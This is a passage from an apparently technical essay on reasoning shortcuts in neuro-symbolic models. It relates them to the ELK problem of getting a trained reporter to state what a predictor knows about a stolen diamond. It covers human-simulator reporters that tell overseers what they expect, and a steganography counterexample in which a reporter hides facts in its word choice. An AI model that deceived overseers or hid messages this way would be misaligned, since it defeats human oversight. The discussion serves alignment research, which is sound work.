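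van Krieken and colleagues tested this on pairs of handwritten zeros and ones, labelled by whether the two digits are different. One network read each digit separately, so the only shortcut was to exchange 0 and 1. All 20 training runs learned to predict the labels, but 11 of them learned the shortcut, and the models were very confident either way.

Researchers disagreed about how much this matters in practice. Faronius and Dos Martires argued in 2025 that independence is not a problem, using a task in which the label is 0 if both digits are 1, and 1 otherwise. Van Krieken and colleagues replied that this task has no shortcuts when one network reads each digit. The network can learn what a 1 looks like from the pairs labelled 0, and then learn to read the digit 0 from the remaining pairs. The rule has the same logical form as the traffic rule, with "neither" replaced by "both digits are 1".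 The 26 shortcuts at the crossroads disappear because the two concepts are now the same kind of thing.

The table compares models on both tasks. One loss function rewards only the correct label, while the uniform loss rewards a model for dividing its probability equally among all the combinations that give that label.

| How the model predicts the two digits | Loss | Concept calibration error, task with a shortcut | Concept accuracy, task without a shortcut |
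|---|---|---|---|
| independently | label | 55% | 99.9% |
| as one choice among four pairs | label | 45% | 69% |
| as one choice among four pairs | uniform | 7% | 76% |
| one digit, then the other given the first | label | 55% | 99.9% |
| one digit, then the other given the first | uniform | 10% | 89% |

A model that can represent the right uncertainty doesn't necessarily learn it. Predicting the digits one after the other removes the independence assumption, but with the label loss the model was as overconfident as before. The uniform loss mostly fixed the overconfidence, but it lowered accuracy on the task where the labels determined the concepts. No combination of model and loss was best on both tasks, so an engineer would have to know whether a task has shortcuts before choosing how to train.

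Sometimes the rule alone determines the right amount of uncertainty. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* derives it from the task's symmetries by dividing probability equally among combinations that a symmetry can turn into one another. If the only symmetry allowed at the crossroads is swapping the two concepts, this gives exactly the averages in the two-member table. The method can't be applied to the vault because nobody has a written rule for it whose symmetries could be found.

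### Diffusion over concepts

*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) introduces NeSyDM, which trains one extractor that can represent dependence between concepts. The extractor begins with every concept masked, meaning its value is unknown, and fills in the values over several steps. Each step treats the concepts as independent, but later steps take account of the values already filled in.

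For a scene with only a red light, an ideal model of this kind might first report a red light with probability 0.5. If it does, it then reports no pedestrian; otherwise, it must report a pedestrian. The two reports are equally likely, and "neither" never occurs. During training, the model learns to restore masked concepts and predict the label, and an entropy term encourages it to spread probability over several combinations.

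The table compares its concepts with those of the DeepProbLog version of bears. Concept scores are accuracies for the digits and F1 scores for the dashcam images.

| Task | Calibration error, bears | Calibration error, NeSyDM | Concept score, bears | Concept score, NeSyDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| four sums of the digits 0 to 4 | 37% | 5% | 43% | 71% |
| sums of two even or two odd digits | 29% | 3% | 0.5% | 20% |
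| dashcam images | 16% | 19% | 19% | 19% |

NeSyDM was much better calibrated than bears on the digits, but slightly worse on the dashcam images. The dashcam result is an exception to Marconato and colleagues' statement in their overview that NeSyDM matches or improves on bears in calibration. The digit results also depended on how the entropy term was calculated. In the best version, the term covered only combinations that gave the correct label, and van Krieken and colleagues give no separate dashcam result for that version. When the term covered all combinations, the calibration error on the four sums was 38%, no better than with bears.

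Awareness can't explain the improvement in digit accuracy, because the labels are consistent with several readings and don't favor the intended one. The architecture or the training procedure must have made that reading more likely in these tasks. We can't assume the same would happen in other tasks, and the concept score on the dashcam images did not improve.

An ensemble also preserves information that a single model may lose. A model might assign a probability of 0.5 to a pedestrian being present because a parked van hides half the crossing, or because the training labels don't determine what counts as a pedestrian. The members of an ensemble should each be unsure in the first case, but in the second they may each be certain and disagree. If a single model outputs 0.5 in both cases, the engineer can't tell from the output whether the system needs a better camera or better supervision.

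### Reporters agree on the training scenes

In the vault example, training models to disagree about concepts on the training data would achieve nothing. People have labelled the answers directly, so any two reporters that fit the labels must agree in every training scene.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn, 2022) introduced DivDis, a method for ordinary classifiers that uses additional, unlabelled data to find different concepts that fit the same labels. Suppose that every waterbird in the training photographs is in front of water and every land bird is in front of land. A classifier could then use either the bird or the background. DivDis trains a network with several outputs that must all fit the labels, while making the outputs as statistically independent as possible on unlabelled photographs that combine birds and backgrounds in other ways. People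 then label a few of those photographs to choose between the outputs.

Suppose we apply this to the four-state vault, using a network with two outputs and unlabelled scenes that contain all four states equally often. Four answer functions fit the training data, which makes six possible pairs. Only the pair "diamond" and "exactly one of the two" is completely independent. The method would therefore tend to find the direct translator, which is encouraging, together with a useless function.

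The difficulty comes when people have to choose between the direct translator and "exactly one of the two". If the diamond is gone and tampering hides this, people will answer "yes". "Exactly one of the two" also gives "yes", while the direct translator correctly gives "no", so this label would make people discard the direct translator. A scene with tampering and a safe diamond would favor the direct translator, but people can't tell the two scenes apart. DivDis works for birds because people can see the bird in the new photographs.

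### What disagreement leaves out

Models that share a bias can all learn the same wrong grounding, and their agreement looks like evidence that the concept is right. In the experiment with pairs of zeros and ones, 11 of 20 runs learned the shortcut. If each run has a 55% chance of doing so, five separate runs will all learn the same grounding only about 7% of the time. But if 95% of runs learned one particular grounding, five runs would all agree about 77% of the time, whether or not that grounding was the intended one. Training the models to differ from one another reduces this risk, but only if training can find the other groundings.

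Disagreement also doesn't show which model is right. A majority vote among those 20 runs would have chosen the shortcut, and averaging a correct extractor with a swapped one shows only that the two concepts are in doubt.

Some disagreements are harmless. Four of the 27 traffic groundings always make the ambulance act correctly, and an equal average of them gives a red light a probability of 0.5 in every scene with a pedestrian. Entropy would flag "red light" as ambiguous, although the ambulance stops for the pedestrian under all four. An engineer can avoid such false alarms by applying the new task's rule to each member's concepts and checking whether the actions differ. The engineer must know the new task in advance, though not which member is right, and this is usually not possible for a reporter that has to answer whatever people ask.

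The worst case for the vault is an ensemble whose reporters are all human simulators. If they all predict the same person's beliefs, they all answer "yes" when the camera shows a diamond, even if a thief has stolen the real one. Adding more of them makes the answer look more reliable but adds no information about the diamond.

Human simulators might disagree if they predict different people. One could model a careless judge and another a judge who notices a suspicious shadow. Their disagreement would help reveal clumsy tampering, but it would disappear when the tampering was good enough to fool both judges. An investigator who saw only the answers might then think the vault had become safer when the tampering had just become more convincing.

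Nobody seems to have published a full analysis of ensembles of reporters for ELK. The original report and the prize competition concentrated on making training favor the direct translator. Stuart Armstrong and colleagues have proposed a related approach called concept extrapolation, in which a system finds several ways to extend a human concept to unfamiliar cases and people choose the one they meant. An ensemble would not count as a complete solution by Christiano and colleagues' standard, because its members could plausibly all be human simulators.

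A more modest use is to trust "the diamond is safe" only when every reporter agrees. This requires just one direct translator among them, and nobody has to know which one it is. But each added reporter can make the rule reject more scenes. As noted earlier, the four functions that fit the untampered scenes never all answer "yes" in a tampered one, so requiring all four to agree would reject every tampered scene, including any where the diamond is safe. A smaller ensemble would raise fewer false alarms, but it might leave out the one reporter that could reveal the theft.

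## Choosing extra supervision to rule out wrong groundings

Once an engineer knows that the traffic labels don't determine the groundings of "red light" and "pedestrian", the next step is to add information that rules out some of the possible groundings. Neuro-symbolic researchers have tried labelling the concepts, giving the model one example of each concept, adding a second task, editing the rules, making the model reconstruct its input, and processing each object separately. Each remedy adds a condition on the remapping *α*, so before using one, an engineer can often count how many remappings would still satisfy all the conditions.

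Marconato and colleagues set out most of these conditions in 2023. Labeling the concepts in state *g* adds the condition *α*(*g*) = *g*. A second task with rule *γ* adds *γ*(*α*(*g*)) = *γ*(*g*) to the original equation. For reconstruction, developers train a second network, called a decoder, to rebuild the input from the reported concepts. This works only if different states get different reports. Separate processing requires each reported concept to depend only on the true concept of the same name. The table applies these conditions to the crossroads, with all four states in the training data.

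| Added to the car's labels | Groundings left | Always right in the ambulance | Only stop needlessly | Drive at a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 27 | 4 | 8 | 15 |
| reconstruction | 6 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| the ambulance's rule as a second task | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| reconstruction and the ambulance's rule | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| separate processing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

### Reconstruction and separate processing

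Extra supervision can reduce the number of possible groundings without reducing the risk. Reconstruction cuts the count from 27 to 6, because each of the three "stop" states must now get a different "stop" report (3 × 2 × 1). But four of those six groundings (67%) make the ambulance drive at a pedestrian, compared with 15 of the original 27 (56%). The share rises because reconstruction rules out the eight groundings that never used the report "red light only" and merely made the ambulance stop too often. Those groundings used at most two reports for the three states. Now one state must get the report "red light only", and in four of the six groundings that state includes a pedestrian.

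In *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato and colleagues give the general formula for full support, which replaces |*S_y*|^|*S_y*| with |*S_y*|! for each label. For the parity of three bits, the number of groundings falls from 65,536 to 4! × 4! = 576. They trained a DeepProbLog model with a decoder on this task, and the model reconstructed the bits but still learned a shortcut.

Reconstruction can fail to exclude a wrong grounding, as the four sums of even digits described earlier show. Six groundings fit those sums. Four of them map two different digits to the same one, so reconstruction would exclude them. The remaining two are the correct grounding and one that maps 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 to 5, 7, 9, 1 and 3. The second gets every digit wrong but loses no information about which digit was in the image.

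Reconstruction is also hard to enforce. A decoder can't redraw a handwritten digit from its value alone, so developers let the extractor pass it extra variables for the handwriting style. The formula assumes that these variables carry only style. If they also carry the digit's identity, the decoder can reconstruct the image without using the concepts.

Separate processing leaves only the intended grounding if the red-light network receives only the traffic light and the pedestrian network receives only the road. The car must go when neither a red light nor a pedestrian is present, so both networks have to identify absence correctly. It must stop for either one alone, so both also have to identify presence correctly. However, somebody first has to find the traffic light and the road in every image, which is a good part of the grounding problem. If the architecture keeps the concepts apart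 without fixing which part of the image each network receives, the complete swap fits again. Digits are easier because each one comes as its own image and the same network can classify them all.

### Which scenes to label

Concept labels are the most direct remedy. If *ν_y* is the number of states with label *y* whose concepts people have labelled, Marconato and colleagues show that the number of fitting groundings is

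*N* = ∏_*y* |*S_y*|^(|*S_y*| − *ν_y*)

A label for an empty crossing adds nothing, since the car's own labels already determine how that state is grounded. Each label for a new "stop" state divides the number of remaining groundings, initially 27, by three. The order of labeling still matters, as the next table shows.

| States with concept labels | Groundings left | Drive at a pedestrian | Left with reconstruction | Drive at a pedestrian |
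|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 27 | 15 | 6 | 4 |
| red light only | 9 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| pedestrian only | 9 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| both | 9 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| red light only, pedestrian only | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| red light only, both | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| pedestrian only, both | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Active learning means choosing the next example to label based on what the model has yet to learn. Choosing the example an ensemble is least sure about doesn't help here, because the three-member ensemble described earlier is equally unsure about all three "stop" states. The scene with only a red light is the worst one to label first without reconstruction, but the best with it. With reconstruction, once "red light only" is assigned to that scene, it can't also be assigned to a scene with a pedestrian. An engineer who knows about the ambulance can make this choice from the table, but not from entropy or the number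 of remaining groundings alone.

Which concept people label also matters. Labeling "pedestrian" in every scene but not "red light" leaves four groundings, all of them safe in the ambulance. Labeling "red light" but not "pedestrian" also leaves four, but two of them make the ambulance drive at people who cross while the light is red.

The number of labels needed for full labelling grows in proportion to the number of concept combinations, which doubles with every added yes-or-no concept. BDD-OIA's 21 concepts allow 2²¹ (about 2.1 million) combinations, though most of them never occur on a road. A flexible extractor can fit the labels for every combination it has seen and still be wrong about one it hasn't. Separate processing reduces the number of labels needed, because a network that has learned what a red light looks like in one scene recognises it the same way in all the others.

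### When the labels are enough on paper

Marconato and colleagues tested several remedies on sums of two even or two odd digits, with a network that read each digit separately. One remedy was to label only the digits 4 and 9. Another was to add an entropy term, which rewards a model for using all the digits about equally often across many images. The table gives the average F1 scores for the digits.

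| Added to the sums | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| reconstruction | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| entropy term | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.539 |
| labels for 4 and 9 | 0.001 | 0.215 | 0.002 |
| reconstruction and labels | 0.019 | 0.615 | 0.002 |
| entropy term and labels | 0.880 | 0.415 | 0.986 |
| all three | 0.962 | 0.472 | 0.985 |

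In the four even sums, the reading of 4 determines the readings of the other even digits, so a label for 4 should settle them all. But DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks scored close to zero with these labels, so they must have misread 4 and 9 too. The Semantic Loss score of 0.215 is roughly what a model would get by reading only those two digits correctly. Training settled on wrong groundings even though they no longer fit all the supervision. Counting the groundings that fit perfectly therefore doesn't show whether a network will learn one of them.

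The dashcam images were harder. Concept labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 0.39 to 0.61 and lowered its action score from 0.71 to 0.68. The entropy term alone raised the concept score to only 0.48, and combining it with the labels gave 0.62. For left turns, the model still merged different situations into one despite the labels. In many images the annotators had marked the concepts needed for a left turn as absent, and every version of the model learned to predict them as absent. The vault example has the same problem, since a model that fits mistaken labels well repeats the mistakes.

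### One example of each concept

A prototype is a representative point for a concept, which a network computes from a few labelled examples. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia train a network to turn each image into a list of numbers, its embedding, and average the embeddings of the labelled examples of a concept to get its prototype. A new image then gets concept *c* with a probability proportional to

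exp(−‖*z* − *p_c*‖²)

where *z* is the image's embedding and *p_c* is the prototype. If the squared distance is 1 to "pedestrian" and 3 to the only alternative, the probability of "pedestrian" is about 0.88.

An ordinary extractor can use the same labelled examples, but each unlabelled image changes the network only according to whether the rule gave the right answer. Ten labelled images have little influence when there are thousands of unlabelled ones. With prototypes, every update also depends on how closely the image resembles the labelled examples.

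With one labelled image per digit as a prototype, DeepProbLog's concept F1 score on the even and odd sums rose from 0.04 to 0.96. The Semantic Loss reached 0.98 and Logic Tensor Networks 0.95. Pretraining the three systems' extractors on the same ten images, plus more than 150 altered copies, gave 0.39 to 0.55. On patterns of colored shapes, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's score from 0.25 to 0.94, but pretraining did nearly as well there. The score fell to 0.65 when one concept had no labelled example and to 0.42 when two had none.

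Prototypes failed on the driving scenes. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled all 21 concepts in 126 dashcam images, but DeepProbLog's concept score rose only from 0.08 to 0.16. Concept collapse fell from 0.82 to 0.35, so the model merged fewer situations, but it still mostly predicted the wrong ones. The unaided model scored 0.39 in the 2023 experiments, so scores from the two studies are not comparable. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues list both prototypes and concept labels as failing to prevent every shortcut on this dataset.

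The theory behind prototypes assumes that the embeddings of each concept form a separate cluster. If they do, one labelled example per cluster excludes as many groundings as labelling every occurrence of the concept. The assumption seems reasonable for handwritten digits, which differ mainly in shape. It seems less reasonable for dashcam images, which show many things at once, so two images that both contain a pedestrian can look very different. In the vault the assumption could do harm, because a convincing fake lies close to the real diamond in any embedding based on appearance. A prototype from an ordinary scene would then group the fake with the real diamond.

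*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* removes one practical drawback of the method, the need to express each task's rules as a new loss function. It introduces Soft-PNet, which stores concept combinations that satisfy the rules and trains the network towards those that best match labelled examples of the concepts. The paper tests Soft-PNet on 4 × 4 Sudoku boards of handwritten digits, labelled only as valid or invalid. Renaming the four digits in any of 4! = 24 ways leaves a valid board valid, so these labels don't determine which digit is which. An earlier method without labelled digits classified 76% of the boards correctly but only 32% of the digits, while a random renaming would get 25% of the digits right on average. With one labelled image per digit, Soft-PNet classified 90% of the boards and 99% of the digits correctly.

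In the paper's results, the F1 score for boards fell most, from 0.88 to 0.03, when the method kept only one stored combination per board instead of several. The paper says that removing the prototypes did the most damage, but that reduced the score only to 0.32. Without prototypes, the model still read 90% of the digits correctly. That would be very unlikely without any labelled images, so this version probably still used them elsewhere in training. The paper leaves driving scenes to future work.

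### Second tasks

Training one extractor on two tasks has the same effect as joining their rules with "and". At the crossroads, adding the ambulance's rule leaves only the four groundings that always produce the correct action in the ambulance. This requires a set of emergency scenes labelled with the right action, including scenes in which the ambulance should pass a red light. If the service also trains the extractor to record whether the light is red in every scene, only the intended grounding is left. The ambulance task and the recording task then amount to labels for "pedestrian" and "red light".

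Some pairs of tasks rule out many more wrong groundings than others. Given the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, a network that reads each digit separately can read the first digit pair in ten ways and the second in six and still get both sums right, giving 60 groundings. The table shows how further tasks on the same two digit pairs reduce that number.

| Labels for each pair | Groundings that fit |
|---|---|
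| sum | 60 |
| sum, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| sum and product | 4 |
| sum, product, and whether the first digit is larger | 1 |

Marconato and colleagues state in their overview that the sum and the product together leave only the correct reading, which seems to be a slip. Reading 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 gives the same sum and product, and so does swapping 2 and 3, because neither operation depends on the order of the digits. The comparison depends on the order, so it rules out these swaps.

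Adding a second task can still work very well. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues trained models on three pairs of digits. With sums alone, all three kinds of model had a concept score of about zero. With products alone, the scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.78, and with both tasks they were at least 0.98. No single remedy did as well in their experiments on even and odd sums, though that is a different dataset.

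### Extra rules

Experts can also add rules that wrong groundings would break. The overview suggests adding the rule that a red light and a green light never occur together. In the version of the crossroads with three concepts, this reduces the possible states from eight to six and the fitting groundings from 186,624 to 4⁴ × 2² = 1,024. The rule excludes the complete swap, which would turn a pedestrian at a green light into a red and a green light together. This works only if the training data includes pedestrians at green lights. One of the 1,023 remaining unintended groundings maps every reason to stop to "red light only", so an ambulance using it would still not stop for pedestrians.

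Adding rules takes less work than collecting labels, but someone has to know which rule is missing, and some tasks don't allow more rules. For example, the rules of addition are fixed, so no one can change them to reduce the ambiguity of an addition task.

In *Moose*, Mashkova, Mohammedsaleh and colleagues (2026) tested extra rules on ontologies in the computer science sense, meaning formal vocabularies of classes and relations. Biologists use one with about 50,000 classes to describe genes. Many of the largest ontologies are written in OWL 2 EL, a language that keeps reasoning fast by leaving out some kinds of statement. It can express the rule that every 2 is even and prime, but not the rule that every image shows one of the ten digits. A model trained with only the rules OWL 2 EL allows can therefore satisfy them by reporting no digit.

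Moose turns such an ontology into an inference layer and lets developers add missing statements, such as that each image shows exactly one digit. In one experiment, the model was given two images, the fact that the second digit was the successor of the first, and facts about which digits were prime. It identified 75% of the digits with the extra rules and 17% without them, compared with 10% for guessing. In another experiment, the model had to derive the relation between the images from two successor steps, and it identified 96% of the digits with the extra rules and 9% without them.

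When the model saw one image at a time and learned only facts such as "even" or "prime", it identified 48% of the digits. More rules could not have helped much, because 3, 5 and 7 are all odd primes and the labels don't otherwise distinguish them. Mashkova and colleagues found a similar limit with pictures of pizzas, where the label "not vegetarian" fitted three of the four recipes. An ensemble built with bears raised accuracy on the toppings from 84.5% to 87.9%. But in the experiment with two successor steps, where the rules already determined the digits, the ensemble lowered accuracy from 96% to 89%. Awareness methods seem worth using only where some ambiguity remains. The experiments involved at most two images at a time, and preparing the inference layer took 40 times as long with four, so the method is far from handling a medical vocabulary.

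### The scene that nobody can label

The vault resembles a crossroads where people have labelled the concepts in every state except "both". For that state, they know only that the car should stop. Three groundings remain, since "both" can map to itself, to "pedestrian only" or to "red light only". The last makes the ambulance drive at anyone who crosses under a red light. If people did not know the right action either, "both" could also map to "neither", and two of the four groundings would be dangerous.

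The ambulance's rule would exclude the dangerous grounding only if someone knew what the ambulance should do in these scenes, and they would have to see the pedestrian to know that. Reconstruction doesn't require anyone to make that judgment. The labels have already assigned the other reports to other states, so "both" is the only report left for a scene with both.

This works because a photograph of a red light and a pedestrian looks different from a photograph of a red light alone. In the vault, however, the camera shows a diamond in three of the four states, and a decoder doesn't need to distinguish those three to reconstruct the video. Developers would have to train it to reconstruct something that differs between them, and the obvious candidate is the predictor's internal state.

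If the reporter answers two questions, whether the diamond is present and whether someone has tampered with the camera, there are four possible states. The untampered scenes fix its reports for two of them and leave the other two free, so 4 × 4 = 16 groundings fit. Requiring a different report for each state leaves only two groundings, the direct translator and one that gets the diamond wrong whenever there is tampering. The requirement rules out the human simulator, which gives three of the states the same report. On the question about the diamond, the two remaining groundings are the same pair that DivDis tends to find.

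One correct answer about a tampered scene would now be enough to choose between them. People cannot get it by watching the video, but they could tamper with the camera themselves and remember where they put the diamond. In the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues consider a strategy like this, in which a person operates the vault and then says what happened. The reporter may still learn to say what a well-informed person would believe, which is right for every trick people can stage but wrong for tricks that only an AI could devise. This difficulty does not appear in the four-state vault because all tampering is treated as one state.

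People could judge more scenes by using AI assistants to investigate each one. Christiano and colleagues object that gradient descent may be a more efficient way to discover facts than science. The predictor might then rely on facts that people and their assistants would not discover in any reasonable time, so they would still be unable to judge some scenes.

### Training a reporter without more answers

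The ELK report also discusses ways to make training favor the direct translator even on questions that nobody can answer. Christiano and colleagues consider none of them a complete solution, because for each one there is still a plausible case in which training favors the human simulator. Most of these methods roughly correspond to remedies for shortcuts.

A penalty on complexity helps only while the simulator is more complex than the translator. The translator gets more complex as the predictor's model of the world becomes more elaborate, but the person being simulated stays the same, so at some point the penalty favors the simulator. The penalty would not rule out the swap in the crossroads example.

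A penalty on computation time is meant to favor the translator for a different reason. The predictor has already computed what happened in the vault, so the translator can look it up, while the simulator has to compute what a person would conclude from the video. However, the simulator can save time by starting from the predictor's results and checking only whether a person would notice anything wrong. Translating could also be slow if the predictor represents the diamond in a very unfamiliar way. I see no counterpart to this proposal among the remedies for shortcuts, since correct and swapped extractors take the same time to run.

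Another proposal penalizes a reporter for depending on downstream variables, which are effects of the facts in question. For example, the camera's view is downstream of the diamond's location, and it is all the human simulator needs. The penalty resembles separate processing, which also limits what each part of a model may read. But a simulator can avoid the penalty by reading the earlier variables and calculating the camera's view from them. In the four-state vault, it would compute "diamond or tampering" without reading the video. It would then need two variables where the direct translator needs one, but this advantage may not hold in a realistic predictor, where the translator might need thousands.

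Consistency checks require that a reporter's answers not contradict each other. For example, it should not say both that the diamond is in the vault and that a thief is carrying it down the street. A simulator of muddled people might contradict itself in this way, but a simulator of careful people would not. After a well-concealed theft, careful people would believe that the diamond is present, that nobody touched the camera and that no thief came, and these beliefs are consistent with each other. The direct translator might even do worse on these checks than the simulator of careful people if human concepts fit the predictor's model badly.

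The compression proposal rewards a reporter if its answers help to describe the predictor's internal state in fewer bits. This is close to the reconstruction in the vault example. "The diamond is gone" gives a decoder information about the predictor's state that the video doesn't, whereas the human simulator's answers add nothing to the video. But compression also rewards false answers if they are informative. A reporter could answer as people expect in the scenes they check and use its other answers as an arbitrary code for the predictor's state, much as the surviving grounding in the vault example swaps "safe" and "missing".

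The last proposal adds a second task by training the reporter to give answers that help another AI do something, such as predict what a hidden sensor would record. A false report that the diamond is safe would mislead the other AI about the sensor, so training should discourage it. The counterexample is steganography, which means hiding messages in innocent-looking text. The reporter could give the answers people expect while conveying the facts through its choice of words, which the other AI learns to decode.

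The ambulance's rule does not have this weakness, because people wrote it and gave "pedestrian" a fixed role. A second AI that learns to interpret the reports is more like the car that learned its own traffic rule, where 216 combinations of rule and grounding fitted instead of 27. The proposal would be safer if people fixed how the second AI uses each answer, but they would then need to know how a missing diamond affects the hidden sensor and be sure that no thief had tampered with that sensor too.

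A penalty that fails alone can still help when combined with others. In the digit experiments, DeepProbLog had a concept score of 0.001 with either the entropy term or the two labelled digits alone, and 0.88 with both. A simulator that is simpler than the translator in some case may not also be faster and more informative about the predictor's state, so a combination of penalties might exclude reporters that no single penalty excludes. To satisfy Christiano and colleagues, someone would have to show that no plausible simulator does well on all the penalties at once.

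## Inspecting internals, and what tests on language models show

Two groundings that give the same answers may still differ inside the network. In a swapped extractor, the part of the network that detects people feeds the variable named "red light". An engineer who found that connection would know about the swap before anyone used the extractor in an ambulance.

### Matching learned concepts to true ones

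The simplest way to inspect a model is to compare each learned variable with the true concepts that people have labelled in a set of images. Concept-based models need this step anyway, because their variables have no names. Bortolotti and colleagues measure how strongly every learned concept correlates with every true one, then pair them using the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the best overall match between two lists.

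Renaming the variables can undo the complete swap, but not the grounding that reports every pedestrian as a red light. The difference shows in how the variables correlate with the real concepts. If the four crossroads states are equally common, the swapped "red light" variable has a correlation of 1 with real pedestrians and 0 with real red lights. Under the other grounding, the same variable has a correlation of about 0.58 with each concept, and the "pedestrian" variable never changes.

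Matching recovers the true concepts exactly if each learned concept is a relabelling of a single true one. Otherwise, as Bortolotti and colleagues point out, the correspondence can be arbitrarily hard to recover. Of the 27 traffic groundings, only the intended one and the swap meet the condition for exact recovery, and these are the two that countrss would count. Another four give each state its own report but mix the concepts. One of them reports "both" when there is only a red light and "red light only" when there are both, so its "pedestrian" variable is true when exactly one of the two is present. That variable has no correlation with real pedestrians, but an engineer with a labelled example of every state could still write a table that translates the reports back. The remaining 21 groundings give the same report for at least two states, so no table can recover the true state from every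 report.

In the experiments on whether the sum of two digits is odd, the models' label scores were at least 0.90, but their digit scores after the best matching ranged from 0.07 to 0.49. The model that scored 0.49 had almost no concept collapse. It used all ten digit values, but evidently did not use each value for a single digit.

These limits apply to the variables that a model reports. Earlier layers of the same network may still distinguish concepts that those variables merge. For example, an extractor that labels every pedestrian a red light might detect people and traffic lights separately and combine them only at the last step. An investigator could then recover the distinction from the network's internals. ELK rests on a similar hope about the predictor. But a whole network has far more places to search than a list of two concepts, which gives an investigator far more chances to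 mistake a spurious pattern for a real one.

### Intervening on a network's state

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to identify the algorithm a trained network runs. Correlations are not enough for this, since a network can contain information it never uses. Researchers therefore change parts of the network's internal state and observe what happens to its output.

Causal abstraction is one framework for such experiments. Researchers propose an algorithm with named intermediate variables and link each variable to a part of the network's state. They run the network on one input, replace the part linked to a variable with the value it has for a second input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which it does.

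At the crossroads, an engineer could take a scene with only a red light and replace the extractor's "red light" value with its value from an empty crossing. The car should now go if the concepts are grounded as intended, but if they are swapped it still stops, because the "pedestrian" variable was what stopped it. This test reveals the swap without a new traffic rule, but it requires a concept label, since the engineer must know that the first scene contains a red light and no pedestrian.

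In a large network, a variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers use an alignment map, an invertible function that rearranges a layer's activity to give each variable its own coordinates. They usually restrict the map to linear functions such as rotations, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens without the restriction.

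They prove that a perfect map then exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm that solves it, under a few assumptions:

- There are at most countably many possible inputs, as with text or digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different states in every layer.
- In every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

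Roughly, if every input produces a distinct state in a layer, a flexible enough map can identify the input from that state and compute any variable the algorithm requires. After an intervention, the map can also supply a state that leads to the required output, so the map itself performs the computation that the researchers attribute to the network.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. In one task, a small network received two pairs of vectors and had to output "true" if the vectors matched within both pairs or within neither. With linear maps, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network kept its intermediate results. With non-linear maps, accuracy was almost perfect in every layer, so this pattern disappeared. Accuracy exceeded 80% even in an untrained network with random weights.

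The other main task used Pythia, a family of language models, and sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The model had to name the recipient. Of the sizes tested, only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned to do this. The non-linear maps still aligned the proposed algorithm with the smaller models, and aligned it perfectly with untrained models of every size. The accuracy of linear maps followed the largest model's progress on the task more closely than the accuracy of non-linear maps did.

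A reporter resembles an alignment map, since it also links a network's state to human concepts. A powerful reporter might therefore answer correctly about the vault by inferring the answer from traces of the video in that state, even if the predictor represents nothing like a diamond. Developers could check for this by training the same reporter on an untrained predictor. If it did equally well there, its accuracy would be no evidence of what the trained predictor represents. If it did worse, it could still be a human simulator, because a human simulator can also use the trained predictor's computations.

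The maps' one clear weakness was low accuracy on test sentences with names that had not appeared in training. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalization should play a crucial role in judging a map. They leave open how complex a map may be, and advise researchers to decide case by case whether they have reason to expect linear representations.

### Whether a map that fits is an explanation

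*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts the theorem, along with its odd consequence that nearly every network implements every algorithm for its task in some minimal sense. The paper compares this to older arguments by Putnam and John Searle that a loose enough definition lets almost any physical system count as running almost any program. It replies that an implementation need not be a good explanation, because a good explanation also predicts what the system will do in new circumstances.

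Suppose a child learns to judge whether two shapes match and whether two faces have the same expression, and then to say whether the two judgments agree. If the child has a general concept of sameness, the same method should work when arrows pointing up or down replace the faces. If the child fails, the concept was narrower than it seemed. The paper cites similar evidence from language models. Huang and colleagues (2025) found that variables located with linear maps helped predict whether a model would handle variants of a task, such as a price comparison in Turkish lira.

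This standard seems right, though it is hard to apply to the vault. An investigator could check that a variable thought to mean "diamond" still works in new rooms and with new cameras, but a variable that meant "the camera shows a diamond" would also pass. To tell the two apart, the investigator would need a case where the diamond had been stolen while the camera still showed it, and would have to know about the theft.

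The paper also adopts three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the part to misrepresent the property. The last condition is hard to apply here. Suppose a variable is on whenever the diamond is present and also during well-hidden thefts. It might represent that the diamond is present, and be wrong during the thefts, or it might represent that the camera shows a diamond, and be correct. Philosophers of mind call this the disjunction problem. The answer matters to the vault's owner because in the first case the predictor may have missed the theft too, while in the second it may represent the theft somewhere else.

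### Counting explanations in small networks

The theorem on alignment maps depends on very flexible maps, but many explanations can fit the same network even without them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that every candidate explanation could be listed. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and learned exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

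They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still give the right answers after everything else is removed, and found 85 perfect ones. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also started from only two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places where interventions matched them perfectly. Both algorithms fitted, in a total of 159 ways.

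The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, even though the search covered only the sparser circuits. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, much as a second task reduces the number of groundings at the crossroads.

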